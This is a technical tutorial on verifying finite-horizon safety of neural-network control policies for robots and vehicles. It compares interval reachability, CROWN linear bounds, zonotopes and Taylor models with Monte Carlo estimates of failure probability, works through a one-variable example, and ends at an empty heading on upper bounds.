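# Verifying the safety of learned policies over finite horizons: interval reachability and sampled failure probabilities

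## What finite-horizon safety means for a learned policy

A learned policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the current state of a system to the next action. Such policies control racing drones, cars and legged robots, where a wrong action can break the machine or hurt someone. Finite-horizon safety means that the system stays out of a given set of bad states for a given number of control steps.

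Engineers judge finite-horizon safety in two main ways. Reachability analysis computes a set that provably contains every possible run of the system. Sampling simulates many runs and counts how many fail. The two kinds of result mean different things but are easy to confuse.

### The closed loop

At each step t the policy π reads the state x(t) and returns an action. The system then moves to its next state:

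x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

Here f is a model of the system, and w(t) is the disturbance, which is anything outside the policy's control that affects the motion, such as a gust or a slipping wheel. The policy and system form a closed loop because each action changes the state that the policy receives next.

A safety claim about this loop also requires three sets and a horizon. The initial set X₀ contains the starting states that the claim covers, the disturbance set W contains the values that w(t) may take, and the unsafe set contains the states that count as failure. The horizon T is the number of steps.

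*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tests verification tools on a robot that must drive past an obstacle. The robot's state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. It starts at rest with both coordinates between 2.9 and 3.1, and its goal lies around the origin. The unsafe set is the square where both coordinates are between 1 and 2, which is on the direct route to the goal. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons adjusts heading and speed every 0.2 seconds. The horizon is 30 steps, so the safety claim covers six seconds of driving. There is no disturbance, so W contains only zero.

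An unsafe set can be defined by a relation between state variables, not only by a physical location. In the cruise-control benchmark from the same collection, a car follows another that brakes abruptly, and failure means that the gap falls below 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed at any of 50 steps. The unsafe set can also change with time, as in a pendulum benchmark that restricts the angle only from step 10 to step 20.

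Reaching a goal is a separate requirement from safety, since a robot that never moves avoids the obstacle but doesn't reach the goal. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that one concrete run that enters a bad state disproves a safety property, while no finite run can disprove the claim that something good will eventually happen.

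Finite-horizon safety is a property of the whole loop, meaning the policy and the system it controls, so checking the network by itself is not enough. For instance, one can prove that a policy never picks "forward" when its sensors show an obstacle directly ahead, even with some sensor noise. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and describe it as the most mature part of the field. But a policy can pass such a test at every step and still crash, because small errors compound and lead the system into states where no good action remains.

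### The worst-case question

Does any allowed start, combined with any allowed sequence of disturbances, lead to failure within T steps? If the answer is no, the policy is safe in the worst case:

for every x(0) in X₀, every w(0), …, w(T−1) in W, and every t from 0 to T, the state x(t) lies outside the unsafe set.

This definition does not depend on likelihood, so a sequence of gusts that would occur once in a billion years counts as much as a calm day.

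The same condition has a second form, in terms of sets. Let R(t) be the reachable set, which holds every state the loop can be in at step t. It follows a recursion that Everett (2021) sets out in *Neural Network Verification in Control*:

R(0) = X₀, and R(t+1) = all states f(x, π(x), w) with x in R(t) and w in W.

The policy is safe in the worst case exactly when none of the sets R(0), …, R(T) overlaps the unsafe set. For nonlinear loops, the exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so tools compute over-approximations, which are simpler sets that contain the exact ones. Each is often a box with one lower and one upper limit per state variable. If no over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, no exact set does either. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never reports "safe" when the modelled system can fail.

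Over-approximation allows a third result, "unknown", which occurs when the over-approximation touches the unsafe set. A real run may fail, or the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system can never reach. Akinwande and colleagues stress that an unknown result does not mean that the system is unsafe. Showing that it is unsafe requires one actual failing run, and the task of finding one is called falsification.

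### The probabilistic question

How often does the loop fail? This has no answer until someone states a distribution over starts and disturbances, from data or from expert judgement. Given one, the failure probability is

p(T) = the probability that x(t) is in the unsafe set for at least one t from 0 to T.

Corso and colleagues write the same quantity as an expected value. If each run scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it does not, p(T) is the mean score. This is why the fraction of simulated runs that fail can serve as an estimate of p(T).

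There is a choice hidden in the word "starts". Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fix the starting state s and let chance enter only through faults. A command may have no effect with some probability, for example, or a "sticky" command may execute twice. The probability p(s, k) of failing within k steps from s then obeys a recursion:

- p(s, k) = 1 if s is unsafe.
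- p(s, k) = 0 if s is safe and k = 0.
- Otherwise p(s, k) is the average of p(s′, k−1) over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities.

For a whole initial set, Bacci and Parker take the largest value of p(s, k) over all its states (strictly, the supremum). This can be much higher than the average. If 1% of the starting states always lead to a crash and the others never do, the average failure probability is 0.01, but the largest is 1. A claim such as "the failure probability is below 1%" is therefore incomplete without saying whether the bound applies to the average over starting states or to each one.

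### How the two answers relate

If the worst-case answer is no, and the distribution puts all its probability on starts in X₀ and disturbances in W, then the worst-case answer covers every run that can occur. None of these runs fails, so p(T) = 0.

The argument needs noise with a known, finite range. Everett assumes this and leaves the distribution unknown. Gaussian noise has no finite range, so the usual remedy is to choose W to be an interval that contains most of the noise. This weakens the conclusion, because a run can still fail if at least one disturbance falls outside W. The probability of that event becomes the upper bound on p(T).

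If each step has one Gaussian disturbance, a single draw falls outside an interval of three standard deviations either side of the mean about 0.27% of the time. Over 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one such draw is about 12.6%. A proof that the policy is safe for every disturbance in this interval therefore guarantees only that the failure probability is at most about 12.6%, though the true probability may be far lower. A wider interval lowers this bound but makes the proof harder to obtain.

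A low failure probability does not imply worst-case safety. Suppose a drone hits a wall exactly when a full-strength gust strikes at each of ten consecutive steps, and each step independently has a 1/10 probability of such a gust. Over a ten-step horizon, the failure probability is 10⁻¹⁰, so a million simulated flights would almost certainly contain no crash. The policy is still unsafe in the worst case, because a gust is allowed at every step.

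A policy can fail in the worst case even if its failure probability is exactly zero. For example, if only a single point in a continuous range of starts leads to failure, a random draw hits it with probability zero. Three mild conditions rule this out: f and π are continuous, the unsafe set excludes its own boundary, and the distribution has a positive density throughout a box of allowed starts and disturbances. Runs close enough to any failing run then also fail, and together they have positive probability, though that probability may still be as small as the drone's.

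The choice between a worst-case guarantee and a failure probability depends on what is known about the disturbance. Showing that no disturbance in W causes failure requires only bounds on the disturbance, but it can be impossible if W contains combinations that would almost never occur. A failure probability gives such rare combinations little weight, but it is only as reliable as the disturbance distribution used to compute it.

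### Why the horizon is finite

No general procedure can check whether a policy stays safe forever. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that, without a step limit, it is undecidable whether a control loop ever enters a given set, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. The proof uses networks with the ReLU function, max(z, 0), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

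The proof uses the loop to simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal kind of program that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Three numbers describe the machine's state at any moment, the current line and the values of the two counters. Schilling and Zimmermann construct a ReLU network that takes these numbers and returns their values after one instruction. The system only feeds the network's output back as the next state. If the unsafe set contains the states whose current line is STOP, the loop enters it exactly when the program halts. Mathematicians have long known that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The proof needs only a single starting state and a network with six hidden layers and integer weights.

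A step limit removes this obstacle for many systems. A ReLU network turns a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, into a finite collection of polyhedra. If the system's dynamics do the same, one can compute the exact reachable set for step 1, check it against the unsafe set, and go on to step 2. Without a step limit, this procedure finds a failure if there is one but may run forever on a safe system. A horizon of T makes it stop after T steps, though it may still require a great deal of computation because the number of polyhedra can multiply from step to step. Schilling and Zimmermann note that the problem is NP-complete even for a single pass through the network.

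A bounded claim also has a time limit, so a proof for 50 steps does not cover step 51. Temporal logic, the usual language for such requirements, has an "always" operator that can cover either a stated time interval or all future time (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). A typical requirement for aircraft is that two planes must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. This requirement is unbounded, but simulated flights end, so simulation can test only a bounded version of it.

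### Sets that the system never leaves

Some systems do admit a proof for all time. It rests on an invariant set S, which the loop cannot leave once inside:

if x is in S and w is in W, then f(x, π(x), w) is in S.

If S contains the whole initial set and no unsafe state, the policy is safe for every horizon, because the trajectory starts in S and each step from a state in S ends in S. Verifying this requires checking only a single step, so there is no need to follow the reachable set through time.

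The difficulty is finding S. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, build it from a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the resting state and positive elsewhere. S consists of the states in some box B where V is at most a level ρ. For every state in S and every allowed disturbance, the verifier must prove that the next state is still in B and that

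V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ν,

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the energy that the policy removes at each step and ν is the most that a disturbance can add. If ν is at most κρ, a state with energy ρ or less moves to one with energy at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. The loop has stayed in S.

To check this condition, someone has to supply V, often by training a second neural network, and a failed check may mean only that V was a poor choice. The inequality must also hold throughout S, including in states that no run from X₀ ever visits. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates of this kind shift the burden of verification rather than remove it, because a learned certificate must itself be verified. If persistent disturbances can eventually push the system into the unsafe set, no suitable S exists, even though the first 20 or 50 steps may be safe.

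Methods for verifying neural policies over unbounded time are recent. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) dates the first one to 2021. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) presented a method for policies with random weights that trains a separate network to represent the invariant set.

Control theorists also compute a related object that is easily confused with S. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) obtains the largest set in which a robot can remain safe indefinitely, as the limit of finite-horizon calculations when these converge. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, use intervals to approximate the largest set of states from which suitable control inputs can satisfy the constraints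 forever. Such sets establish that safe actions exist, but not that a particular trained policy takes them.

### A running example

A system with one state variable is small enough to work through by hand:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The policy is a network of two ReLU neurons:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

When x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero, which leaves u = −0.5x. When x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the second outputs −x, which again gives u = −0.5x. The network is therefore linear, so we can work out the true behaviour of the loop and compare it with each method's results.

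The initial set is the interval [−0.1, 0.1], and failure means |x| > 1. In the undisturbed version, w is always zero. In the disturbed version, W is the interval [−0.6, 0.6]. For failure probabilities, the initial state is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], and in the disturbed version each w(t) is drawn independently and uniformly from W. Both distributions stay within the allowed sets, so if failure is impossible in the worst case within a horizon T, the failure probability at that horizon is zero.

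## Interval reachability: a box that contains every run

Interval reachability replaces the single state of a simulation with a box. It starts from a box B(0) that contains the initial set and computes boxes B(1), …, B(T), each containing every state the loop can be in at that step.

### Arithmetic on intervals

If one number lies between 1 and 2 and another between 10 and 20, their sum lies between 11 and 22. The general rules are:

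- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- k·[a, b] = [ka, kb] if k ≥ 0, and [kb, ka] if k < 0
- [a, b]·[c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd

An increasing function g maps [a, b] to [g(a), g(b)], so ReLU turns [−1, 3] into [0, 3]. For a function that rises and falls, such as the sine, the bounds are the smallest and largest of its values at the two ends and at any peak or trough in between.

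*A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) calls an interval version of a function an inclusion function if its output always contains every value the function takes on the input interval. Replacing each operation in a formula with its interval version gives an inclusion function for the whole formula. The resulting interval is always valid, but it may be wider than necessary, and its width can depend on how the formula is written. For x between −1 and 1, (x + 1)² gives the exact range [0, 4], while the equivalent x² + 2x + 1 gives [0, 1] + [−2, 2] + 1 = [−1, 4].

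### From one box to the next

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies an activation function such as ReLU. Suppose that input i lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ] and that a neuron computes z = b + Σ Wᵢhᵢ from the inputs hᵢ. The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit:

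lower limit of z = b + Σ (Wᵢ⁺lᵢ + Wᵢ⁻uᵢ)

upper limit of z = b + Σ (Wᵢ⁺uᵢ + Wᵢ⁻lᵢ)

Here W⁺ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise, and W⁻ is the weight if negative and zero otherwise. Applying the activation function to both limits gives the input intervals for the next layer. This procedure, called interval bound propagation, ends with an interval U(t) for each action and takes little more computation than running the network twice.

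The next box then follows from the system's equation. If F is an inclusion function for f, then

B(t+1) = F(B(t), U(t), W).

A short induction proves that every run stays in these boxes. At step 0, x(0) lies in B(0) because B(0) contains the initial set. Now suppose that x(t) lies in B(t). Interval bound propagation guarantees that the action π(x(t)) lies in U(t), and the disturbance w(t) lies in W by assumption. The next state f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)) therefore lies in F(B(t), U(t), W), which is B(t+1). The argument holds for any start in the initial set and any allowed sequence of disturbances, and it requires nothing of the network except its weights. (It does assume exact arithmetic, and computers round.)

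In the undisturbed running example, x(0) lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The two neurons receive x and −x, which both lie in [−0.1, 0.1], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 0.1]. The action is −0.5 times one output plus 0.5 times the other:

U(0) = [−0.05, 0] + [0, 0.05] = [−0.05, 0.05]

B(1) = [−0.1, 0.1] + [−0.05, 0.05] = [−0.15, 0.15]

The policy halves the state, so the true reachable set is [−0.05, 0.05]. The computed box is valid but three times as wide as that set, and it is wider than B(0) even though every run moves towards zero.

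### Why the boxes are too wide

The interval for the action in this calculation is exact, because the policy outputs every value from −0.05 to 0.05. All the excess comes from the last addition. Reaching 0.15 would require x = 0.1 and u = 0.05 at the same time, but the policy outputs 0.05 only when x = −0.1.

The dependency problem arises when a variable appears more than once in an expression, because interval arithmetic lets it have a different value at each appearance. For example, x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] when x lies in [0, 1]. A closed loop almost always has this structure, because the state appears once in the system's equation and again inside the policy. A disturbance that enters only once and does not depend on the state does not widen the result in this way. Adding W = [−0.6, 0.6] to the exact set for step 1 gives [−0.65, 0.65], which is also exact.

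The other source of excess width is the shape of the box. Suppose a system rotates every state by 45 degrees about the origin at each step, and the initial states fill a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. After one step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square has limits ±√2 and twice the area. The next step rotates this whole box, including the corners that no run can reach, and encloses the result in a larger box. After eight steps every state is back where it started, but the box has limits ±16. This growth, called the wrapping effect, needs at least two state variables, so it does not occur in the running example.

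Postponing the enclosure can remove the wrapping effect, which better bounds on the network cannot do. In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain that for a chain of linear maps, this means multiplying the matrices first and computing a box only at the end. Eight 45-degree turns multiply to a full turn, which leaves every point in place, so the final box has the correct limits of ±1.

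### Linear bounds on the network

The dependency problem calls for bounds that still contain the state. CROWN, an algorithm published in 2018, bounds the policy's output between two linear functions of x instead of two constants:

C₁x + d₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ C₂x + d₂ for every x in the box.

The terms in x can then cancel against the x in the system's equation before anyone inserts the limits of the box.

To find such functions, CROWN needs two straight lines around each neuron's activation function. Suppose that the input z to a ReLU lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive. The graph of ReLU lies below the line that joins its two end points, u(z − l)/(u − l). It lies above the line αz for every slope α from 0 to 1. For the two neurons in the running example this means:

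- αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.05
- −αx ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.05

The action is −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). Its upper bound combines the lower line for ReLU(x) with the upper line for ReLU(−x), and its lower bound combines the other two lines:

−(0.25 + 0.5α)x − 0.025 ≤ u ≤ −(0.25 + 0.5α)x + 0.025

Adding x gives bounds on the next state:

(0.75 − 0.5α)x − 0.025 ≤ x(1) ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.025

With α = 0, the largest possible value is 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.1, so the box is [−0.1, 0.1]. With α = 1, the largest value is 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05, so the box is [−0.05, 0.05], which is exact. The choice of α therefore determines whether the method proves that the interval shrinks, even though α has no effect on the policy.

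Slope 0 is better for bounding the action alone. It gives the exact range [−0.05, 0.05], while slope 1 gives [−0.1, 0.1]. But choosing slope 0 for that reason would make the next-state box twice as wide as necessary. A common fixed rule uses slope 1 when the neuron's input interval extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 when it extends further below. Here the interval is symmetric, so the rule doesn't determine which slope to use.

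Verifiers therefore optimise the slopes. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can adjust thousands of slopes by gradient descent, stop at any time, and still have a sound result. These slopes are the "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier used in the previous section to check invariant sets.

In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the user represents a closed loop by writing the policy and the system's equation as one computation graph, a list of elementary operations in which each passes its result to the next. The verifier then computes linear bounds for the entire graph, so it can choose slopes for the next state and not merely for the action. This gives a box for one step, and repeating the calculation gives the later boxes. The system's equation can itself be a neural network. The bounds are also differentiable, so a training program can calculate how a small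 change in the policy's weights would alter them. Developers can use this to train policies that are easier to verify.

This precision takes more computation. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, report that the number of operations in CROWN is proportional to k²N³ for a network with k layers of N neurons. Interval bound propagation, the special case of CROWN in which both lines around each neuron are flat, needs about kN² operations.

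### One trajectory for both limits

Physical models usually give the rate of change of the state, dx/dt = f(x, u, w), instead of the next state. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan compute boxes for these continuous-time systems by treating the limits of the box as moving points.

The key fact is that a run cannot jump out of a box. To fall below the lower limit of variable i, it must first touch the face of the box where xᵢ equals that limit. So it is enough to move the lower limit at least as fast downwards as any state on that face can move, and similarly for the upper limit:

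- rate of the lower limit of xᵢ = a lower bound on fᵢ over the face where xᵢ is at its lower limit
- rate of the upper limit of xᵢ = an upper bound on fᵢ over the face where xᵢ is at its upper limit

A system with n state variables therefore gives 2n equations, one for each moving limit, which together form an embedding system. Simulating it once produces the boxes for the entire horizon, rather than a single run of the original system. The proof covers only the exact solution of the embedding equations, but the case studies solve them numerically with Euler's method, which advances in short straight steps and introduces a small error.

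The bounds on each face depend on which actions the policy may take there. The crudest method allows every action the policy takes anywhere in the box. A "hybrid" method computes CROWN's linear bounds once for the whole box and evaluates them on each face. A "local" method runs CROWN separately on each face. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the local boxes lie inside the hybrid ones, and the hybrid boxes lie inside the crude ones.

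They compared the crude, local and hybrid versions on a vehicle with four state variables: two position coordinates, heading and speed. The policy has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and sets the driving force and the steering angle. They trained it on 65,000 simulated trajectories to imitate a conventional planner that drives to the origin around a circular obstacle. The hybrid and local boxes were close in size and much smaller than the crude ones, but the local version took much longer because it calls CROWN n times at every integration step, while the hybrid version calls it once.

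### Why the policy's dependence on the state matters

Restricting attention to faces recovers part of what the dependency problem loses. A small example by Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, shows how much is at stake. The system has two state variables and a linear policy:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂

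The system is stable without control, and the policy makes it return to zero faster. The task is to find a box with limits ±ξ₁ and ±ξ₂ that no run can leave.

Suppose first that the analysis uses only the range of the policy's outputs over the box. It must then allow for every output in that range at every state, including the most harmful one. At the state (0, ξ₂), on the upper face, the policy outputs −3ξ₂, which pushes the state back into the box. But the policy outputs +3ξ₂ at the opposite state (0, −ξ₂), so the analysis must allow for that value at (0, ξ₂) too. This gives dx₂/dt = −2ξ₂ + 3ξ₂ = ξ₂, which is positive, so the run appears to leave the box. The same happens for every box, so the method finds none that contains every run.

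Using the policy's range on the upper face alone fixes x₂ = ξ₂ but still treats x₁ as a separate variable in the system and in the policy. The largest rate is then

ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ + 3ξ₁ − 3ξ₂ = 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂,

which is zero or negative when ξ₁/ξ₂ is at most 5/4. Substituting the policy's formula before taking any bounds gives dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − 5x₂. The largest rate on the face falls to 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂, so ratios up to 5/2 are acceptable. The other variable requires a ratio of at least 1/2 in both cases.

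For a neural network, the corresponding substitution replaces the policy with CROWN's linear bounds and f with bounds on its derivatives. The paper calls this method interaction-based and the one that uses separate bounds on each face interconnection-based. The interaction-based box is never larger when f is linear, but either can be better when f is nonlinear. On a bicycle model, the interaction-based boxes were tighter at first but then got worse, because the derivative bounds loosen as the box grows. Both boxes contain every run, so their intersection does too and is at least as tight as either.

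To test how the methods scale, Jafarpour and colleagues used a line of vehicles with four state variables each. A neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader around an obstacle, and each of the others follows the vehicle ahead by a conventional tracking rule. The task was to compute reachable sets for 1.5 seconds of driving. They compared their methods with two tools that use more elaborate sets than boxes, POLAR and JuliaReach. The times are in seconds:

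| Vehicles | State variables | Interconnection-based | Interaction-based | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.35 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 1.37 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 | 3.14 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 9.74 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.42 | 46.4 | 4,256 | failed |

With 200 state variables, the fastest interval method took under three seconds, while POLAR took more than an hour. POLAR and JuliaReach had a slightly easier problem, without the disturbances or the limit on acceleration. The interaction-based method took 44 seconds longer than the interconnection-based one, but its boxes were generally tighter.

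The speed comparison was less one-sided on smaller problems. The interconnection-based method verified the cruise-control benchmark from the previous section in 0.40 seconds, against 1.39 for POLAR and 0.26 for JuliaReach. It also proved in 0.24 seconds that a spacecraft obeys a speed limit for 40 seconds while docking, which took POLAR 43.7 seconds. On a third benchmark, in which a mass on a spring with a rotating weight has to reach a goal region within five seconds, POLAR took 0.14 seconds and the interconnection-based method took 5.6.

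The interval method succeeded on the rotating-weight problem only when the program tracked limits on x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as well as on x₁ and x₂. These extra limits cut diagonally across the corners of the box, which reduces the wrapping effect. On the other benchmarks in the same collection, the interval methods could not prove the requirement because the horizons were long enough for the excess width to build up.

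### Splitting the initial set

The simplest way to tighten boxes is to cut the initial set into pieces, follow each piece separately and take the union of the results. Cutting the running example's initial set at zero gives the pieces [−0.1, 0] and [0, 0.1]. For the right-hand piece, ReLU(−x) is zero, and plain interval arithmetic gives an action in [−0.05, 0] and a next state in [−0.05, 0.1]. The left-hand piece gives the mirror image, so the union is [−0.1, 0.1], compared with [−0.15, 0.15] without the cut. With ten equal pieces, the union shrinks to [−0.06, 0.06].

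CROWN-type bounds gain more from the same cut. On each side of zero, one neuron is switched off and the other passes its input through unchanged. Both are therefore linear, and a single cut gives the exact interval [−0.05, 0.05] whatever slope α the verifier would have used. Bounds that use derivatives have a similar advantage for smooth systems. Halving the width of a piece divides their excess by about four, while it only roughly halves the excess from plain interval arithmetic.

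Halving each of a box's n variables produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes, which is 16 for the four-variable vehicle, 4,096 for a system with 12 variables, and more than 10⁶⁰ for the line of 50 vehicles. Because the number grows so quickly, programs must choose where to cut.

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) presents a method that divides a box only when its width is predicted to exceed a chosen limit. During each control interval, the program follows the box for a short time, measures its growth rate, and predicts its width at the end of the interval. If the prediction is over the limit, the program returns to the start of the interval and divides the box. Bounding the network usually takes most of the time, so the program can also reuse a box's network bounds for the smaller boxes made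 from it.

On the vehicle model, two rounds of cuts at the start gave a final box of volume 1.99 in 1.85 seconds when the program bounded the network only on the larger pieces. Bounding it on the smallest pieces too reduced the volume to 0.80 but took 4.27 seconds. Cutting adaptively gave about the same volume, 0.79, in 3.33 seconds, which is about a fifth less time. Most of the gain in precision therefore came from the finer network bounds.

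Alpha-beta-CROWN makes many more cuts practical by running on graphics processors. To prove that a quantity F(x) is positive throughout a box, it computes a linear lower bound on F and checks whether the smallest value of that bound is positive. Only if it is not does the program cut the box and repeat the check on the parts. Li and colleagues report that a single processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program can also split on a neuron, treating "input positive" and "input negative" as separate cases, as the cut at zero did in the running example. The "beta" in its name refers to the way it includes these conditions in the bounds. Even with parallel hardware, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

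### Zonotopes and Taylor models

Another option is to replace the box with a set that fits better. A zonotope is a centre c plus a combination of fixed vectors gᵢ, called generators:

c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₘgₘ, where each ξᵢ can be anything from −1 to 1.

Applying a linear map to the centre and the generators gives the exact image of the set. When the square turns by 45 degrees at each step, its generators turn with it, so there is no wrapping effect.

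Nonlinear functions still require an approximation. A zonotope method can enclose a ReLU with inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 as 0.5z + 0.025 + 0.025ξ, where ξ is a new variable for the error. Writing the initial state of the running example as x = 0.1ξ₀ and following it through both neurons gives

x(1) = 0.05ξ₀ − 0.0125ξ₁ + 0.0125ξ₂,

which ranges over [−0.075, 0.075]. This is half as wide as the box from plain intervals. The first term is the exact answer, and the others are the errors from the two neurons.

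Those errors also slow the calculation. Every ReLU whose input can have either sign adds a generator, so a network with 200 hidden neurons can add up to 200 at each step. To keep the calculation manageable, tools regularly merge small generators into a box, which brings back some of the excess that the zonotope avoided.

Polynomial zonotopes also allow products such as ξ₁² and ξ₁ξ₂, which lets them represent curved sets. For example, the points (x, x²) with x between −1 and 1 form a piece of a parabola. A polynomial zonotope describes it exactly as (ξ, ξ²), while an ordinary zonotope has to include points off the curve. The number of terms grows quickly as such expressions pass through further nonlinear functions. Checking whether a curved set touches the unsafe set is also harder, so a tool may have to enclose the curved set in a simpler shape or split it.

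A Taylor model describes the current state as a function of the initial state. It consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, with a guarantee that the state reached from x(0) lies in p(x(0)) + I. Wang and colleagues distinguish such functional bounds from bounds that give only the set of possible states. Tracking how the current state depends on the initial state lets terms cancel across many steps, not just within one.

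POLAR-Express, the tool that they present, encloses each ReLU with a Bernstein polynomial, a smooth curve that lies on or above the function and is furthest from it at zero. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the polynomial of degree 1 leads to the same enclosure as the zonotope. Degree 2 gives

ReLU(z) = 2.5z² + 0.5z + 0.0125, with an error of at most 0.0125.

In the running example, the two squared terms cancel, so x(1) = 0.5x with an error of at most 0.0125. The resulting interval is [−0.0625, 0.0625], compared with [−0.075, 0.075] for degree 1.

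As with the slopes in CROWN, the tightest bounds on one part of a calculation do not always give the tightest bounds on the whole. Wang and colleagues compare two polynomial approximations of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function. The first has the narrower error interval on its own, but after composition with the preceding part of the calculation, its error is about ±0.047, compared with ±0.025 for the second. POLAR-Express therefore tries both types of polynomial and keeps the one with the smaller error after composition.

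The polynomials in a Taylor model grow quickly with the number of variables. A full polynomial of degree 3 has 35 coefficients for four variables, 455 for 12, and about 1.4 million for 200. The tool needs one such polynomial for every state variable and must update them through every layer of the network. The wrapping effect also still enlarges the error intervals unless the tool postpones enclosing them, as POLAR-Express does. On Wang and colleagues' diverse benchmarks, which had up to 12 state variables, POLAR-Express was faster overall and gave tighter bounds than the six other tools. Harapanahalli and colleagues consider POLAR, JuliaReach and similar tools very accurate but too computationally demanding to verify systems while they operate. Taylor models suit difficult dynamics with few variables, while boxes suit large systems, short horizons and calculations that must finish within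 seconds.

### What the verdicts mean

A "safe" verdict is a proof about a mathematical model, so it applies to the real system only if the equation f, the disturbance set W and the network's weights match that system. If the box from plain interval arithmetic avoids the unsafe set, the result is as certain as one from the most precise Taylor model, even though the box is looser.

An "unknown" verdict can come from a loose bound or a real failure, and the box alone does not distinguish the two. The running example shows both cases. Suppose its undisturbed version must satisfy |x(1)| ≤ 0.12. The policy satisfies this easily, but plain interval arithmetic gives [−0.15, 0.15] and cannot prove it. Linear bounds prove it with any slope. Now suppose the requirement is |x(1)| ≤ 0.04. Plain interval arithmetic again gives "unknown", but here the policy fails, since the run from x(0) = 0.1 reaches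 0.05.

Tighter bounds can prove safety in the first case, and one failing run is enough to show that the policy is unsafe in the second. Alpha-beta-CROWN therefore has a third verdict, "falsified", for when it finds a specific input that violates the condition. In a calculation over several steps, that input may be a state that no run reaches. If the program starts from B(1) = [−0.15, 0.15], it may find that the state 0.14 leads to failure one step later, but no run of the example is at 0.14 after one step. The violation counts as a failure of the policy only if a simulation from the initial set reaches the unsafe set. A Taylor model can help find such a run because its polynomial indicates which initial states lead closest to the unsafe set.

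## Direct sampling: failure probability from simulated runs

Direct sampling, or Monte Carlo estimation, runs the closed loop many times in simulation and counts the failures. It requires a simulator and a distribution over starts and disturbances. Each run has three stages:

1. Draw a starting state x(0).
2. At each step, get an action from the policy, draw a disturbance w(t) and compute the next state.
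3. Stop and record a failure if the state is unsafe, or record a success if the run stays safe through step T.

After N runs with fresh random draws, K of which failed, the estimate of the failure probability p is K/N.

Statistical model checking uses such runs to check a requirement. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version for neural policies in which the network only supplies actions, so the method does not examine the network's weights.

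### Why the size of the system does not matter

Each run fails with probability p. If the runs are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = N!/(k!(N − k)!) · pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

This formula contains only N and p, so a larger network or a state with more variables does not change how many runs a given bound requires, though it makes each run slower and may change p. If 1,000 runs of the 50-vehicle system from the previous section produce no failures, they give the same bound as 1,000 failure-free runs of a system with one variable. The steps within a run depend heavily on each other, but this doesn't affect the bound because each run counts as one sample.

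Sampling can test policies that are too large for set-based methods. Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions or billions of parameters generally require black-box testing.

Direct sampling needs a probability for everything that varies. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, warn that the method cannot handle models that combine random behaviour with choices that have no probabilities. A disturbance known only to lie in W is such a choice, so the tester has to pick a distribution for it before sampling.

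Any failing run also proves that the modelled system is unsafe in the worst case, but no number of successful runs can prove that it is safe.

### Upper bounds on the failure probability

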